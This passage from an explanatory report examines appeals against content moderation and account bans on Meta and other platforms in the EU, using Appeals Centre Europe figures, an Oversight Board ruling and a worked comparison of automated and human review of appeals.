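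Selection also affects the 59 per cent figure. The Centre overturned 52 per cent of removals and 63 per cent of decisions to leave a reported post up. Only about 10 per cent of complaints to Meta about posts left up on Facebook in the first half of 2025 led to a removal, whereas the Centre overturned 55 per cent of the Facebook decisions of this type that it reviewed. The Centre may apply Meta's rules more strictly than Meta does, but it also sees different cases. Across all platforms, about half of the disputes it reviewed over posts left up came from three civil society organisations that monitor hate speech, which look for clear violations and know how to present them.

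These organisations also use appeals to identify what automated filters miss. The Slovak association digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others, most of them in Slovak, which the platforms' filters had missed or never assessed. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84 per cent of the digiQ cases it reviewed. These confirmed misses give engineers examples in one language to work with, though the figure does not measure what share of Slovak hate speech the filters miss.

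After more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three organisations, the Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. At User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in almost 90 per cent of TikTok cases and about 13 per cent of Meta cases, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. They all work for either User Rights or a company that sells moderation services, so they have an interest in the system's growth. The contrast between the platforms is still striking, because one body measured both in the same way.

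### Wrongful account bans

People who are banned can lose their photographs, contacts and customers, which is usually worse than having a single post removed. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97 per cent of them automatically. It received 3.8 million complaints about closures and restored about 860,000 accounts, or some 4,800 a day. The restored accounts were only 0.8 per cent of the number closed, and most of the closed accounts were probably fake. Some restorations may not have corrected a mistake, for instance if the owner of a hacked account regained control of it. But even if only a quarter of the restored accounts belonged to people who had done nothing wrong, that would be more than 200,000 people in six months.

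Account bans became the largest category of dispute at Appeals Centre Europe soon after it began accepting them in June 2025. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests about bans, over 5,000 of them eligible, and had reviewed the content in fewer than 150. It upheld the ban in about two-thirds of those. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post that led to a ban, or send only the short description from the user's profile. The user then wins by default but usually cannot make the platform reopen the account.

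*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 4 June 2026) was the Board's first decision on a permanent ban. Meta had closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers and had itself referred the case to the Board. Two of the account's posts showed a woman journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board considered these credible threats and upheld the ban.

The Board was much more critical of the procedure, which had also failed the journalist. Meta did not review the threats promptly. It looked at them together only after she had complained to employees she knew, and it closed the account only after a second internal review. The Board concluded that a woman without such contacts would have had no recourse. The rules were also hard to follow. On one page, Meta wrote that it could restrict posting for 30 days after five violations, and on another, after ten.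 On Instagram, Meta had no penalty between blocking live broadcasts and permanently closing the account.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms. Most came from users who did not understand why they had lost an account or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others had been hacked, could not find a way to appeal, or were rejected within moments of appealing.

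People who respond to such a consultation, like people who appeal, are not a random sample, and the Board itself called their reports anecdotal. The reports are still hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Some of the bans may predate that statement, or a program may reject many appeals before they reach the stage that Meta regards as final.

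Under the Board's principles for fair appeals, users should be able to give written reasons, learn what part automation played, and still see the explanation after losing access. The Board also warned that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process reviews the decision again.

Meta publicly answers the Board's formal recommendations and had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. This decision contained no recommendations because it was a pilot. Meta's report presented the Board's review of account closures as a gain in "account appealability", but users still cannot bring such cases to the Board themselves. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell credits Meta with an AI support assistant, launched earlier in 2026, that can help people see why a post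 came down and follow an appeal. Better information would help with notice and reasons but would not change who decides.

### Letting AI decide appeals

Automated review is fast, which is especially useful for posts. The Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms came back only after the awareness campaign had ended. A program could have reread it within seconds, and a language model could have taken the Portuguese caption into account. Outside review is much slower, taking an average of 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe.

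A program can review appeals quickly, but it can repeat the first program's error just as quickly, even if a different developer built it. The risk is smaller if the reviewing program receives new information, such as the user's explanation or the exchange that preceded the post.

Suppose 1,000 people appeal against a ban, and 360 of them did nothing wrong. An appeals program reinstates 200 of the 360, along with 20 of the 640 who broke the rules. Human reviewers would decide every case correctly, but people would wait 20 days for a decision. The table compares three arrangements over a year.

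| Who decides | Innocent people restored | Days that innocent people spend banned | Rule-breakers restored | Cases for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 200 | 58,400 | 20 | 0 |
| Reviewers alone | 360 | 7,200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Program may accept appeals, reviewers decide the rest | 360 | 3,200 | 20 | 780 |

The program alone is fast but does worst, because 160 innocent people stay banned for the whole year. Letting the program accept appeals but not reject them keeps most of the benefit. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which would narrow the gap between them and the program. If reviewers decided every appeal themselves and wrongly rejected about 41 per cent of the valid ones, innocent people would spend as many days banned as under the program alone.

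Scammers could exploit the third arrangement by submitting thousands of appeals to learn which wording the program accepts. A platform could therefore exclude some bans, such as those for fraud or child abuse, from automatic restoration and send these appeals straight to people. The men whom Instagram falsely accused would then have had to wait, but a person would have read their appeals.

Staffing is a weaker objection to human review of complaints than to human review of every removal. Facebook and Instagram received about 15.3 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025. At five minutes each, reviewing them would require around 1,900 people working six productive hours a day. Meta put its whole safety and security team at about 40,000 people in 2025, before it announced the shift to AI. More people would probably appeal if they expected a proper hearing, and other parts of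 the world would need reviewers too. Even so, a company that has automated its first decisions has saved enough labour to cover much of this work.

For a minor penalty on a single post, a quick second opinion from a different model may be all that most users want, provided they can still ask for a person to review the decision, as European law in effect requires. That may not be enough for a permanent ban, because a wrongly rejected appeal continues to harm the user every day.

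### Using appeals to find the cause

Meta monitors how many appeals each automated tool attracts and how many succeed. If the figures look abnormal, engineers may investigate, recheck an entry in an image bank or have people label a sample of the tool's recent decisions. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use the rulings of outside bodies in a similar way, to adjust thresholds and retrain moderators. The rulings would need to include reasons, because engineers can't tell from a default decision what to correct.

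Training directly on successful appeals uses examples only from people who appealed. If speakers of one language appeal four times as often as speakers of another, the next version of the classifier will be trained on four times as many corrections in the first language, even if the classifier made the same number of errors against both groups. Engineers can reduce this imbalance by adding randomly chosen decisions that nobody appealed.

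A platform can also search for cases that resemble a successful appeal and reopen them without waiting for a complaint. In the first example, 1,000 of the 10,000 removals were wrong, and only 50 of those affected appealed. If half of the wrongful removals came from a single misread phrase, tracing a few successful appeals back to that phrase would let the platform restore 500 posts, ten times as many as the appeals did. Michigan eventually reopened old fraud findings in this way, but some of the people it cleared had already lived with the accusation for years.
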